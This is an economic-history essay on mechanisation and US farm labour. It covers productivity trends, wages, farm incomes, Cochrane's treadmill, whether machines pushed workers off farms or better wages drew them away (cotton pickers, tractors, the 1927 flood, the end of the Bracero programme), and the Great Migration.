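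Tractors first replaced horses and mules. In 1915 more than a quarter of harvested cropland grew feed for these animals, and farm people in those years spent about 16 percent of their working hours caring for them. By 1960 nearly all of that land grew something else, so tractors increased the food supply even where they did not raise yields.

Output per worker equals output per acre multiplied by acres per worker, which allows a rough estimate of how much of the gain in output per worker came from machines. Pardey and Alston find that land was 3.8 times as productive in 2007 as in 1910. Labour was 16.7 times as productive, so each unit of labour must have covered 4.4 times as much land. Measured by growth rates, higher output per acre accounts for just under half of the rise in output per worker, and more acres per worker for just over half.

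Machines are the main reason one person can farm more acres. Most of the rise in output per acre came from seed, fertiliser, better livestock and the land released from growing horse feed. These causes overlap, because electric pumps raise yields through irrigation and weedkillers save labour. But machinery probably accounts for far less than the whole fifteenfold rise.

Some of the gain also came from reorganising farms. The economist Zvi Griliches estimated in 1963 that a farm using 10 percent more of every input got 13.6 percent more output. Gardner attributes 1.5 percentage points of the 2 percent annual productivity growth between 1940 and 1960 to such economies of scale and to the correction of an earlier excess of labour and shortage of capital. If that is right, people leaving farms was partly a cause of higher productivity as well as a result of it.

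### The slowdown after 1990

Pardey and Alston's main measure is multifactor productivity, which is output divided by all inputs combined, including labour, land, machinery and materials. It grew by 0.83 percent a year from 1910 to 1950, by 2.12 percent from 1950 to 1990, and by 1.16 percent from 1990 to 2007. Farm output from the same inputs would double in 33 years at the 1950–1990 rate and in 60 years at the 1990–2007 rate.

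Pardey and Alston regard the recent rate of productivity growth as a return to normal after a one-off surge. Farmers adopted many new inventions within a few decades, but many machines were profitable only on larger farms, so farmers didn't get the full benefit until they could take over land from neighbours who sold. The number of farms fell fastest around 1959, in the middle of the surge. Pardey and Alston also tested whether public research could explain the pattern. The stock of knowledge from past research grew ever more slowly from the 1920s or 1930s onward, so it might help explain the slowdown but can't explain the surge.

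USDA economists disputed the slowdown for years. The index that Gardner builds from USDA data also shows no sign of one through the 1990s, but he gives a good reason to doubt the index. USDA treated machinery as worthless after a fixed number of years, so it left out about 3 million of the 3.9 million tractors that farmers reported in 1997. Leaving out machines makes productivity look higher than it was. Pardey and Alston make the stronger case, although their data stop in 2007 and don't show whether the slowdown lasted.

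The dates can also be used to test whether farm productivity determined farm wages. If it did, wages should have grown slowly before 1940, fastest between 1950 and 1990, and more slowly again afterwards.

### What hired workers earned

A hired farm worker earned about 11 cents an hour in 1910. Prices rose roughly twentyfold over the century, so 11 cents was worth at most about $2.20 in 2000 dollars. The average hourly wage in 1995 was $6.54. The real wage therefore roughly tripled, while output per worker rose at least fifteenfold.

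Gardner also describes a tripling of hourly wages, from $2 to $6 for farm workers and from $4 to $12 for factory workers, in 1992 prices. He dates both increases to between 1970 and 1980. This contradicts his account of manufacturing wages rising throughout the century, so the starting date is presumably a misprint for a much earlier one.

Farm wages are usually compared with factory wages. In 1912 farm workers earned 11.7 cents an hour and manufacturing workers 27.5 cents, a ratio of 0.43. The ratio was about a half in the 1920s and dropped to 0.3 in the Depression. Farm wages fell behind again in the 1950s and 1960s, when factory pay was rising quickly, and began to catch up after 1965. The ratio was back at about a half from 1970 and rose slightly in the 1990s.

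The pay of hired farm workers relative to factory workers did not follow productivity closely. It fell during the first half of the productivity surge and rose slightly after the surge had ended. It followed conditions in the rest of the economy more closely. In the Depression, high unemployment drove people into farm work, and between 1931 and 1933 about 750,000 more people moved to farms than left them.

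These ratios compare only cash wages, so they understate the pay of farm hands, who often received board and lodging as well. Suppose a farm hand got $40 a month plus board and lodging worth $20, while a factory worker got $80 and paid for his own. The cash ratio is 0.50, but including board and lodging raises it to 0.75. If living costs were also 10 percent lower in the country, the ratio would be 0.83. Geography also distorts the comparison, because farm work was concentrated in the low-wage South, so national averages partly compare Southern wages with Northern ones.

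Lee Alston and T. J. Hatton made these corrections in 1991. They estimated, as Gardner reports, that farm wages fell from 95 percent of factory wages in 1925 to 57 percent in 1941.

On the cash figures, hired farm workers earned about half as much as factory workers both in the 1920s and after 1970, so their relative pay seems to have changed and then returned to its earlier level. On the corrected figures, a hired hand in 1925 was paid nearly as well as a factory worker, and relative pay collapsed over the next sixteen years, when farm productivity was growing slowly. If later workers received much less in kind, which seems likely, their relative pay never recovered. The corrected ratios end in 1941, though, and joining them to later cash wages would be guesswork. Still, the Depression reduced relative farm pay far more than any burst of mechanisation did.

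Gardner notes that hired farm workers still earned only a little more than half as much per hour as nonfarm workers in 1998, and that their families had the highest poverty rate of any occupational group except domestic servants.

### The end of the farm labour survey

Gardner's ratio stops around 2000, and nobody can now extend it to 2026 on the same basis. The best source for later years was USDA's Farm Labor Survey, in which the department asked 18,000 farm operators how many workers they hired, for how many hours and at what wage. USDA announced on 28 August 2025 that it was ending the survey, the country's only survey of agricultural employers, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *USDA ends the Agricultural (Farm) Labor Survey*. The American Statistical Association's *National Agricultural Statistics Service* confirms the cancellation, and the Data Rescue Project's *National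 Agricultural Statistics Service Farm Labor Surveys* still listed the survey as discontinued as of July 2026.

USDA proposed relying on the Labor Department's general employer survey, the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS), for farm wage data. A ratio that used the old survey up to 2024, its last full year, and the OEWS afterwards would reflect changes in who answers the questions as well as changes in wages.

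The survey also directly affected pay. Each year the Labor Department sets a minimum pay rate for foreign workers on H-2A visas, which are temporary permits for seasonal farm jobs. DTN Progressive Farmer's *USDA Wants to End Farm Labor Survey* (2025) reported that on the day USDA ended the survey, the Labor Department announced a return to a rule that based this rate on the survey alone.

The department then wrote a new rule with lower rates. Clayton (2026), in *Trump Administration's H-2A Farmworker Wage Rule Struck Down by Federal Judge*, puts the resulting cut in migrant workers' pay at an estimated $2.46 billion. A federal court in California ruled against the change in August 2026. Wallace (2026), in *Trump’s farmworker pay cut moved $2.5 billion a year*, reports that the department has until 30 December to replace the rule, which covers nearly 400,000 seasonal jobs, and that the earlier,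 higher rates will return if it misses the deadline.

Spread evenly, the cut comes to more than $6,000 per job each year. Because no machine was involved, it strongly supports the sceptics' claim that rules and employers can substantially change farm pay on their own.

### What farm families earned

Farm operators did much better than hired workers. An early estimate put income per person on farms in 1918 at 53 percent of the national average. In Gardner's series, which compares whole households, farm families fell further behind nonfarm families after the First World War and did not regain their prewar relative position until the mid-1960s. They caught up in the 1990s. In 1991 median income was $30,270 for farm households and $30,120 for nonfarm households. Dimitri and colleagues report that by 2002 average farm household income was almost $8,000 above the national average.

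The poorest farm families gained too. The poverty rate among farm families fell from 31 percent in 1965 to 10.1 percent in 1991, while the rate among other families fell from 15 percent to 11.5 percent.

The real median income of farm households grew fastest in the 1960s, by 5.8 percent a year. These gains are weak evidence that productivity raised farm pay, because farming supplied less and less of the income. The share of farm households with some off-farm income rose from 54 percent in 1970 to 93 percent in 2002. Household income includes these earnings, so a family that keeps forty cows but lives mainly on a teacher's salary can count as a prosperous farm household.

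Real net income from farming, measured per farm in 1992 dollars, fell between 1910 and 1940. It then rose from $7,000 in 1940 to $19,300 in 2000, an average of 1.7 percent a year.

### Cochrane's treadmill

Cochrane argued that competition takes away even this kind of gain by lowering the price of the crop, a process known as his treadmill. Suppose 100 farms each grow 1,000 bushels of corn at a cost of $3 a bushel and sell them at $4, so each earns $1,000. A new seed raises a farm's harvest to 1,200 bushels and adds $300 to its total costs. The price elasticity of demand is 0.5.

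| Farms using the new seed | Price per bushel | Income with the seed | Income without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4.00 | – | $1,000 |
| 1 | $3.98 | $1,481 | $984 |
| 50 | $3.31 | $667 | $306 |
| 99 | $2.79 | $44 | −$213 |

The first farm to use the seed earns almost 50 percent more than before. As others adopt it, the harvest grows and the price falls. Once half the farms have switched, the adopters earn less than they did at the start, but they have no reason to switch back because the farms without the seed earn even less. The last farm without it is losing money and must either adopt it or quit. If it adopts, each of the 100 farms earns $33, and buyers get 20 percent more corn while spending 17 percent less.

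The outcome depends on how much the new method saves. In this example it cuts the cost of a bushel only from $3.00 to $2.75. If it had cut each farm's total costs to $2,000, all 100 farms would have ended up earning $1,333 each, more than they began with. Olmstead and Rhode likewise note in *Crops and Livestock* that falling prices need not hurt farmers if they result from falling costs.

Net income per farm fell from 1910 to 1940, when productivity was growing slowly, and nearly tripled over the next sixty years, when productivity was growing fast. This is the opposite of what Cochrane's treadmill account predicts. The collapse of export demand after the First World War and the Depression that followed explain the earlier decline better than tractors do.

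Cochrane's argument fits total farm income much better than income per farm. In 1940 about 6.1 million farms earned $7,000 each, or $43 billion in all. In 2000 about 2.1 million farms earned $19,300 each, or $41 billion. American farmers as a group made no more from farming in 2000 than in 1940, despite the surge in productivity between those years. Income per farm rose because only a third as many farms shared the money. The average farm grew from 175 acres in 1940 to 487 in 1997, a factor of 2.8, and net income per farm grew by the same factor. The farmers who stayed earned more because they had taken over their neighbours' acres, and buyers of farm products received most of the benefit of higher yields, as Cochrane said they would.

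Subsidies complicate the comparison. The federal government has supported farm prices or incomes since 1933, and until 1996 it also paid or required farmers to limit what they grew. Those measures slowed Cochrane's treadmill by holding prices up. The income figure for 2000 also includes emergency payments that Congress voted each year from 1998 to 2001. Without them the total would have been smaller, which strengthens Cochrane's case, but it is hard to say by how much because Gardner's county comparisons found little lasting effect of subsidies.

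Household incomes on small and large farms converged between 1950 and 1994, though they should have drifted apart if technical progress had hurt all but the early adopters. Gardner ranks farms by sales and compares household income at each percentile with the average for all farms. At the twentieth percentile, household income rose from 69 percent of the average in 1950 to 90 percent in 1994, while at the ninety-fifth it fell from 248 percent to 132 percent. Most of this convergence came from off-farm wages. The treadmill could therefore have held down a small farm's income from corn without impoverishing a family that no longer depended on corn.

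Cochrane was right about who gained from cheaper food, but his claim about what would happen to the farmers who remained was wrong, or at least unproven.

### Who the averages describe

Comparisons across the century are also difficult because "farm worker" and "farm family" have changed in meaning. A million and a half hours of work can come from 600 full-time farmers or from several thousand people who farm at weekends. Family members' share of farm workers fell only slightly, from 75 percent in 1910 to roughly 70 percent in the mid-1990s, but hours worked changed more. Pardey and Alston estimate that operators' own labour fell from 13 billion hours in 1949 to 3.5 billion in 2007, and that hired workers' share of all farm hours rose from 20 to 32 percent. Household income reached parity while farm families were dividing their time between two jobs, and the income series does not show whether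 they worked longer to achieve it.

Some farm work moved to factories. Farms once bred their own draft animals, grew the animals' feed, saved seed and churned butter. Factory workers now build the tractors and process the food, and they count as manufacturing employees. Output per farm worker therefore rose partly because factory workers took over some of the work once done on farms.

The disappearance of sharecroppers also raised average farm incomes through a composition effect, like the one among the ten clerks. The census counted each cropper's plot as a separate farm and the cropper as its operator. The South had 776,000 sharecroppers in 1930 and 121,000 in 1959. Removing hundreds of thousands of the poorest operators from the count raises the average even if nobody's income changes. A change of definition in 1974, when the government stopped counting farms with sales under $1,000, had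 much less effect. Gardner found that the old definition would have lowered the median farm family's income in the 1980 census by only $22.

Hired workers' average pay depends on the mix of jobs. In 1995 field workers earned $6.13 an hour and supervisors $10.27. In a workforce made up of these two groups, raising the share of supervisors from 5 to 15 percent would increase the average wage by 6 or 7 percent, even if pay for each job stayed the same. The skills involved have also changed. Driving a combine is a different job from swinging a scythe, but wage series group both as one occupation.

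Legal status may matter most for recent decades. An H-2A visa ties a worker to the employer who sponsored it, so a guest worker who hears of better pay at a warehouse cannot simply take the job. In the one-occupation model, these workers have close to zero mobility, and higher wages in town do little to raise theirs. The ratio of farm to factory wages includes them in the same series as the hired hands of 1925, who could leave.

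## Whether machines pushed workers off farms or better wages drew them away

The effect of farm machinery on pay depends largely on why people left farming. In the pull case, factories and shops offer better wages, so farmers have to pay more to keep workers, and they buy machines because labour has become expensive. In the push case, machines get cheaper or growers need fewer workers for some other reason, so workers compete for fewer jobs and their pay falls. Farm employment shrinks in both cases, so researchers can't distinguish them by counting workers, but they can to some extent by looking at wages.

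### What each explanation predicts

In the earlier example, growers switched to the harvesting machine once the wage passed $1.50 an hour. City factories might bid the wage up past that point, or the manufacturer might make the machine a third cheaper to run, which would lower the break-even wage to $1. The pickers who remain can earn up to $1.50 if factories caused the switch, but only $1 if the cheaper machine did.

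Both forces usually operate at once, and then a falling wage shows which was larger but not how many people each one moved. Let *pull* be the percentage of workers who would leave if the farm wage stayed the same, and *push* the percentage by which growers would cut hiring at that wage. Let d be the percentage by which growers cut hiring when the wage rises by one percent, and let s be mobility, as before. Setting the number of workers growers want equal to the number willing to work gives

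Δw = (pull − push) / (d + s)

ΔL = −(d × pull + s × push) / (d + s).

The wage falls whenever push exceeds pull, but the loss of jobs also depends on d and s. If push is 6 percent, pull is 4 percent, mobility (s) is 0.2 and d is 0.7, the wage falls by 2.2 percent and pull accounts for 70 percent of the lost jobs. If d is instead 0.03, the wage falls by 8.7 percent and pull accounts for only 9 percent. When d is very low, growers hire nearly the same number of pickers at any wage, so if one leaves for a factory, they raise pay until someone else takes the job. The numbers in this example are close to those in the main dispute about cotton, which is mostly about the size of d.

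### The cotton harvest

Cotton picking is the best test because one kind of machine took over one task within about twenty years. International Harvester began commercial production of mechanical pickers in April 1948. By USDA's count, machines harvested 8 percent of upland cotton, the main American type, in 1950 and 78 percent in 1964.

Witnesses quoted in *Better Opportunities or Worse?* (Grove and Heinicke, 2003) disagreed about the cause. Mae Bertha Carter remembered the arrival of mechanical pickers as "the time we was told to leave the farm". A tenant farmer in Humphreys County, Mississippi, said the number of machines grew every year from 1950, until people on the plantations picked only the ends of the rows, and on the biggest plantations nothing at all. But planters in the Mississippi Delta told researchers in the early 1950s that machines had not displaced a single person on their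 land. In South Carolina in 1950, between 75 and 100 growers bought mechanical pickers in case they ran short of labour, but kept harvesting by hand.

*The Cotton Harvester in Retrospect* (Peterson and Kislev, 1986) was the first study to estimate the two effects across the cotton belt. It attributed 79 percent of the reduction in hand picking to higher nonfarm wages and 21 percent to cheaper machine harvesting. Peterson and Kislev used data from 1930 to 1964 for 12 states, leaving out Texas and Oklahoma, where many growers used a different machine that stripped the whole plant. Because wages and employment affect each other, they estimated the supply of pickers and the demand for them together. They reasoned that if machines had pushed workers out, the researchers and companies that developed the machines would share responsibility for the social costs. The campaigners against the tomato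 harvester also argued this.

Peterson and Kislev's two percentages measure pull only relative to machines, so they would add up to 100 even if the two causes together explained a small part of the decline. The machine prices are also doubtful. Hardly anyone could hire a mechanical picker before 1948, so Peterson and Kislev had to construct a price for about half of the period. They assumed that the ratio between the charges for harvesting cotton and wheat was the same in 1930 as in 1949, and filled in the years between with an index of machinery prices. They defended this by arguing that an experimental picker of the 1930s had essentially the same design as later commercial ones. Grove and Heinicke reply that engineers had changed the design substantially by 1942 and then spent years adapting it to local conditions.

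Grove and Heinicke studied the same 12 states from 1949 to 1964 and rebuilt most of the data. Earlier researchers had measured the cost of hand picking by the piece rate, which was paid per 100 pounds of raw cotton. But growers sold lint, the fibre left after cleaning, and in 1960 a bale of lint took 1,597 pounds of hand-picked cotton in Arizona and 1,334 pounds in Mississippi. Growers also paid to recruit, transport and sometimes house their pickers. Grove and Heinicke included these expenses, and they counted the cotton that machines left in the field or spoiled as a cost of machine picking. For nonfarm wages, they replaced the national manufacturing average with the pay a farm worker might realistically get, averaged between the home state and the state where most of its migrants went.

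The rebuilt costs are informative even before any statistical modelling. The figures are in cents per pound of lint, at 1960 prices.

| Region | Machine, 1949 | Hand, 1949 | Machine, 1964 | Hand, 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West | 6.9 | 13.1 | 3.3 | 10.5 |
| Mississippi Delta | 9.4 | 11.8 | 5.6 | 7.7 |
| Southeast | 11.1 | 10.7 | 8.0 | 8.5 |

Hand picking became cheaper in all three regions, by about a third in the Delta and a fifth in the other two. The real piece rate fell by 31 percent, twice as much as the price of cotton. If better jobs elsewhere had been the main reason workers left farms, hand picking should have become more expensive.

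The fall in the piece rate exaggerates the loss to workers, though. A picker could make up for the cut by gathering 45 percent more cotton a day, and an 81 percent rise in yields per acre may have made part of that increase possible. In the same states, the real hourly wage for farm work before the harvest rose by about 1.2 percent a year, while nonfarm pay rose by 1.9 percent a year. So farm workers' pay fell relative to nonfarm pay, but it isn't clear that workers earned less in real terms for a day in the fields in 1964 than in 1949.

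Grove and Heinicke then estimated how much each cause contributed to the yearly decline in hand-picked cotton, measured in bales rather than people. The results vary a lot with the form of the model. A minus sign means the factor slowed the decline.

| Version of the estimate | Cheaper machines | Lower cotton prices | Higher nonfarm wages | Higher yields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply and demand, with yields affecting both | 47% | 3% | 4% | −24% |
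| Supply and demand, with yields affecting only supply | 10% | 4% | 26% | −27% |
| Single equation | 56% | 9% | −7% | −39% |
| Single equation, with controls for each year | 65% | 17% | −4% | −32% |

The second row uses Peterson and Kislev's form of the model and nearly reproduces their result. When only machines and nonfarm wages are counted, as in their calculation, pull's share is 73 percent in the second row and 7 percent in the first. The two rows use the same data and differ only in whether yields affect growers' demand for pickers. That choice changes the estimate of d from 0.72 to 0.03, while mobility is 0.19 in both.

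Grove and Heinicke have the better argument about yields. More cotton per acre requires more picking, so yields belong in the demand equation. Yields also rose as machine costs fell, so leaving them out hides some of the machines' effect.

The exact shares are still unreliable. None of the estimates of d and s differs significantly from zero. Together, the components in the first row imply that picking pay should have fallen by about 16 percent a year, but it actually fell by less than 3 percent. Nonfarm wages have the wrong sign in the last two rows, since better pay in town can hardly have kept people picking cotton. Grove and Heinicke attribute this to the close correlation between nonfarm wages and yields, which makes their effects hard to separate. When they instead took d and s from earlier studies of southern farm labour, machines explained 32 percent of the decline, cotton prices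 13 percent and nonfarm wages 10 percent. These figures are probably the most sensible, and they still show a much larger push than pull.

Machines were only part of what pushed workers off farms. Southeastern growers picked almost all their cotton by hand until the end of the 1950s, and in 1958 a machine still cost them more than pickers did. Yet by then the cost of hand picking there had dropped from 10.7 cents in 1949 to 8.4 cents. Machines could have lowered pay in the Southeast only indirectly, by helping western growers sell cheaper cotton.

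Federal policy is a more direct explanation. The government limited how much cotton each grower could plant, and in 1956–58 and 1964 the Soil Bank programme paid growers to plant grass instead. In 1958 it took 4.9 million acres out of cotton, equal to 29 percent of the land planted in 1956. Growers in Alabama, Georgia and South Carolina planted about half of what they were allowed to, while those in Arizona and California planted more than 90 percent. Holding other causes constant, Grove and Heinicke estimate that hand-picked cotton fell by at least 13.8 percent a year when the Soil Bank was running, compared with an average of 9.3 percent for the whole period. They mark those years in their model only with a yes-or-no variable, so the estimate could also include the effect of the 1957–58 recession. They argue against this because unemployment was almost as high in 1961, when hand-picked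 cotton had no similar drop.

The historian Donald Holley's re-estimate falls between the two studies. He used Peterson and Kislev's framework with actual machine costs for 1949 to 1964, and attributed 60 percent of the decline to higher industrial pay and 40 percent to machines. Leaving out the 1930s and the war therefore seems to have reduced the share attributed to higher pay, though that share was still larger than the one for machines. The rest of the gap between the two studies comes from Grove and Heinicke's treatment of yields, their better wage data and their inclusion of cotton prices and government programmes.

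The period matters because factories and the armed forces took the most labour from the cotton fields during the Second World War. Grove and Heinicke accept that Peterson and Kislev may be closer to the truth for those years. The economic historian Gavin Wright similarly called the 1940s a decade of pull and the 1950s a decade of push. Richard Day thought that rising wages had stimulated the development of the picker, and that machines then pushed workers out of the Delta.

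These two claims are compatible, because a labour shortage in the 1940s helped bring funding for the technology that made labour unnecessary in the 1950s. Growers feared at the end of the war that their workers would not come back, and in 1946 Congress doubled the money for agricultural research. Scientists used it to redesign all of cotton growing around the mechanical picker, including the use of chemicals to kill weeds. Until the late 1950s most growers needed people to thin and weed the cotton by hand, which gave them a reason to keep workers who could also pick it. Once chemicals did the weeding, they no longer had that reason.

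### Tractors

Tractors affected many more workers than cotton pickers did. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) estimates how many more workers American farms would have needed in 1960 to do the same work with horses. According to USDA, by 1944 tractors were saving 940 million hours of field work and 760 million hours of animal care a year. There was no official estimate for later years, and the effect of tractors had become hard to separate from that of the harvesting machines they pulled. Olmstead and Rhode therefore credited tractors with three quarters of the labour saved before the harvest and none of that saved during it. This added 1.74 billion hours, for a total of 3.44 billion, or about 1.72 million full-time workers.

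Those workers equal 27 percent of the fall in farm employment since 1910. A more generous estimate, which credits tractors with all the labour saved before the harvest and a quarter of that saved during it, raises the share to about 35 percent. But these are estimates of how much labour tractors replaced, not of whether the workers had already left. A tractor saves the same number of hours whether the farmer's sons have already left for Detroit or he has just dismissed two hired men.

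Farm size gives some evidence on whether tractors or departures came first. Large farms could spread the cost of a tractor over more acres, but a farmer with a tractor could also take on more land. Olmstead and Rhode estimated both effects together and found that larger farms led to more tractors and that tractors led, to a smaller extent, to larger farms. People who left and sold their land to neighbours therefore helped tractors to spread, and the spread of tractors also led people to sell and leave.

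The clearest case that better wages drew workers away comes from Manuelli and Seshadri (2014), in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*. Economists had long wondered why tractors took half a century to replace horses, and had suggested obstacles such as a lack of credit or information. Manuelli and Seshadri built a model without these obstacles, in which farmers always choose the more profitable method, and it still produced slow adoption between 1910 and 1960. Adoption was slow partly because tractors kept improving, but more because farming with horses took a lot of labour and became unprofitable only when wages rose.

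The timing of tractor adoption suggests that cheap machines alone did not push workers off farms. According to Stokey's (2018) summary of the evidence, the quality-adjusted price of a tractor fell sharply early on, but this did not lead to widespread adoption. Wages were roughly constant until 1930 and then fell slightly. If cheap machines had been enough to push workers out, farmers should have switched sooner.

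Olmstead and Rhode would dispute that adoption was so slow. A farmer who already owned healthy horses had little reason to scrap them, so horses stayed in use long after most farmers had stopped buying new ones. The price of horses and their feed also fell as tractors spread, which made horses cheaper to keep. The number of surviving horses greatly understates how quickly farmers who were choosing between the two switched to tractors. Tractors were also changing quickly while wages were low. Models that could work among growing crops rose from 38 percent of sales in 1935 to 85 percent in 1940. The first rubber-tyred model appeared in 1932, and within six years nearly all new tractors had rubber tyres.

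A model that reproduces the timing shows that rising wages could explain it, but doesn't show that they did. Still, together with the early fall in tractor prices, the model makes it more plausible that better wages drew workers away when tractors spread than when the cotton picker did in the 1950s.

Tractors could also lower farm incomes without replacing workers. They replaced horses, which freed land that had grown feed, and Olmstead and Rhode think the extra food from that land almost surely depressed crop and livestock prices between the wars. This is a form of push, but it would also have hurt farmers who never bought a tractor, and their household accounts would show only low farm earnings.

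### New Deal payments and evictions

In the South, many families lost their place on the land in the 1930s, when there was little better work to draw them away. Mechanical cotton pickers can't have been the cause, because they were still rare in 1945. The federal government probably contributed by paying landowners to take land out of cotton under the Agricultural Adjustment Act, starting in 1933.

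The payments gave landlords two reasons to get rid of sharecroppers. A plantation that stopped planting 40 percent of its cotton had work for only about six of every ten families. Sharecroppers, unlike day labourers, also had a claim to part of the payment. If a landlord received $1,000 for idle land and owed his sharecroppers $300 of it, he could keep the full amount by evicting them and hiring some of them back by the day to pick his cotton.

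Evictions could then make tractors worthwhile. Economic historians, notably Warren Whatley, have argued that planters had been slow to buy tractors because they still needed all their workers for the autumn harvest. A tractor cut the labour needed to plant and cultivate cotton by about 30 percent, but planters used year-long contracts to secure workers for the harvest, so a tractor in spring only idled workers they were supporting anyway. Once evicted families had become a pool of day labour, a planter could use a tractor in spring and hire pickers in autumn.

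In this account, as in the pull explanation, the tractor arrives after the workers have lost their tenancies. But no better job has drawn them away, and labour is cheap. Identifying pull therefore requires knowing whether wages were rising, as well as the order of events.

### The 1927 flood

It is hard to tell from national trends whether wages affected the use of machinery or the reverse, because both changed for many reasons. An event that removed workers from some places and not others can help by serving as a natural experiment. In *When the Levee Breaks*, Hornbeck and Naidu (2013) used the Mississippi flood of 1927, when the river broke through its levees in 145 places and covered 26,000 square miles.

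Local white planters controlled the refugee camps, where the Red Cross held almost half of the Black population of the flooded areas in Arkansas, Louisiana and Mississippi. Guards beat people who tried to leave, and planters had workers returned to them. Many Black families concluded that the planters' promises of protection were worthless and went north. The flood is useful for testing how growers respond to losing workers because neither machines nor rising northern wages had made these families leave.

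Hornbeck and Naidu compared 163 cotton-growing counties in four states from 1900 to 1970, by how much of each county the flood had covered. They compared counties only within the same state and allowed for differences that existed before 1927. By 1930 the Black share of the population was 14 percent lower in a fully flooded county than in one that stayed dry. Most of the difference persisted for decades.

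Farming then became more mechanised in the flooded counties, though slowly. In 1930 there was no clear difference in the value of farm equipment between flooded and dry counties. By 1940, equipment in a fully flooded county was worth about 46 percent more than in a dry one, after adjusting for soil, terrain and distance from the river, and by 1970 it was worth more than twice as much. The number of tractors also grew faster in flooded counties, but it started so low that the difference in 1940 was about one extra tractor for every 25 farms.

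The gap widened for decades, and farmers in the flooded counties initially replaced their mules. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that the flood destroyed old equipment and farmers replaced it with new. In that case, the gap should have appeared at once and narrowed as farmers elsewhere replaced theirs. Hornbeck and Naidu also looked at counties near other large southern rivers that had not flooded, and found no similar changes.

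So a loss of workers can cause mechanisation. But the planters had lost cheap labour, not labour in general. The total population of the flooded counties hardly changed because white people moved in, and they could leave more easily than Black workers could if the pay was poor. The planters did not welcome the change. They had tried to stop Black workers from leaving, and land values did not jump afterwards, which suggests that mechanisation was not a profitable opportunity they had overlooked.

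No wage data exist for individual counties, so Hornbeck and Naidu can't test whether pay rose. The value of crops per resident grew much faster in the flooded counties, which fits with higher labour costs but doesn't prove that workers earned more.

### The end of the Bracero programme

A study of the other large experiment, the end of the bracero programme, focuses on wages. Between 1942 and 1964, agreements with Mexico let American employers hire Mexican men, known as braceros, for seasonal work. At its height the programme supplied almost half a million farm workers a year. The US government ended it on 31 December 1964, mainly to raise the pay of American farm workers.

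Officials soon declared success, and the Secretary of Labor, Willard Wirtz, pointed out that farm wages had risen in 1965. Later writers repeated the claim for decades, but wages had also risen in states that had never employed braceros. In 1982, Morgan and Gardner estimated that wages in seven states had been lower while the programme ran. They looked only at states with many braceros and did not adjust for the general rise in wages, so any early period in their data would have appeared to have low pay.

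Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, re-examined the question using government archival records of how many braceros worked in each state. In 1955, braceros made up more than a fifth of seasonal farm workers in each of six states, including California and Texas, and about a third on average across the six. Other states employed a few or none. If braceros had held down pay, wages should have risen faster after 1964 in the states that lost the most braceros.

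After the bracero program ended, wages rose at about the same rate in states that had employed many braceros as in states that had employed few, and somewhat faster in states that had employed none. The number of American seasonal workers did not detectably rise.

The expected wage increase depends on what growers can change. Clemens and colleagues calculated it for a state where braceros had been 30 percent of the seasonal workforce. If growers had kept the same equipment, methods and crops, wages should have risen by about 12 percent. The expected increase falls to 3 percent if growers could buy more of the same equipment, and to zero if they could also switch to different methods or crops. The data are inconsistent with both the 12 percent and the 3 percent increases.

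The break-even wage, at which hand and machine picking cost the same, explains why a loss of workers may not raise pay. Suppose some tomato growers in a state pick by hand, others use a machine, and the break-even wage is $1.50. If a third of the pickers leave, a grower who can't find labour at $1.50 switches to the machine instead of offering $1.75. Machines harvest more acres, and the wage stays at $1.50.

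The record for individual crops fits this account. Tomato harvesters had been on sale since the late 1950s, but few California growers used them until the programme ended, when they adopted them almost at once. Adoption did not jump in Ohio, where growers had hardly employed braceros. Cotton and sugar beet growers also mechanised faster where they had relied on braceros, although the sugar beet figures include only one year after the programme. No machine could yet pick asparagus, strawberries, lettuce or celery, and production of these crops fell in the states that had used braceros, relative to the states that had not.

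An alternative explanation, that growers hired the same men without papers, is unlikely. Mexican records show 179,298 braceros leaving Mexico in 1964 and 179,535 returning. American border arrests barely rose in the next few years, although the Border Patrol had slightly more staff.

Some wage gains might not show up in state averages. Clemens and colleagues measured wages for hired farm labour generally, while braceros did seasonal work in particular crops, so the data might miss a raise for lettuce cutters. The researchers also concede that changes in machinery and crops may not be the only reason wages failed to respond. But in states that had braceros, the average included their wages. If growers had paid them less than other workers, their departure should have raised the average even if nobody got a raise, which makes the absence of any increase more convincing.

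The result also makes it harder to use wages to separate push from pull. In the Bracero case, farms lost the workers first, for a political reason, and wages stayed flat because machines were already available. Flat wages while workers leave are therefore not enough to show that machines pushed them out.

### Which came first

The flood and the end of the Bracero programme show that losing workers can lead growers to mechanise, but both were unusual events that removed workers suddenly, so they don't show that this is what usually happened. The cotton evidence shows the opposite sequence, in which cheaper machines and federal payments reduced the need for pickers while picking rates fell. Better wages probably mattered more during the war and in the spread of tractors, and machines mattered more in the cotton fields of the 1950s. A single percentage for the whole century would mean little,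 because someone who left a farm for a war plant in 1943 and someone whom a landlord evicted in 1935 count equally in the decline of farm work.

The cost of machine picking may matter more for pay than whether the push from machines or the pull of better wages came first, because it limits what growers will offer hand pickers. In the Delta, hand picking cost 2.4 cents a pound more than machine picking in 1949 and 2.1 cents more in 1964, although both had become much cheaper. One would expect the gap to change this little if the limit on pay fell as the machine improved.

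## What became of people who lost farm work

A cotton picker who left Arkansas in 1955 dropped out of the averages for farm pay, whether he found a job in a Detroit car plant or no job at all. To learn what happened to people who left, researchers have to find the same people before and after the move.

In Norway, a personal identifier links each resident's census, school and tax records over a lifetime. American researchers usually have to match people across old census forms by name, age and state of birth, which works badly for women because most changed their surname when they married. The government also keeps names on census forms confidential for 72 years, so the forms from 1960, when machines were taking over the cotton harvest, stay closed to the public until 2032. The linked American evidence is therefore mostly about men and an earlier period.

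### Black men who left the South

In the Great Migration, millions of Black southerners moved to the cities of the North and West. It began on a large scale during the First World War, when northern factories needed workers and immigration from Europe had stopped. About 90 percent of African Americans lived in the South in 1910, and about 50 percent in 1970.

Collins and Wanamaker (2013), in *Selection and Economic Gains in the Great Migration of African Americans*, searched the 1930 census for a sample of 28,215 Black males who were 40 or under and living in the South in 1910. They found reliable matches for 5,465. One in five of these men had left the South by 1930. More than half of those who stayed were farmers or farm labourers in 1930, compared with 2 percent of those who left. Nearly 60 percent of the migrants worked as unskilled labourers or machine operatives.

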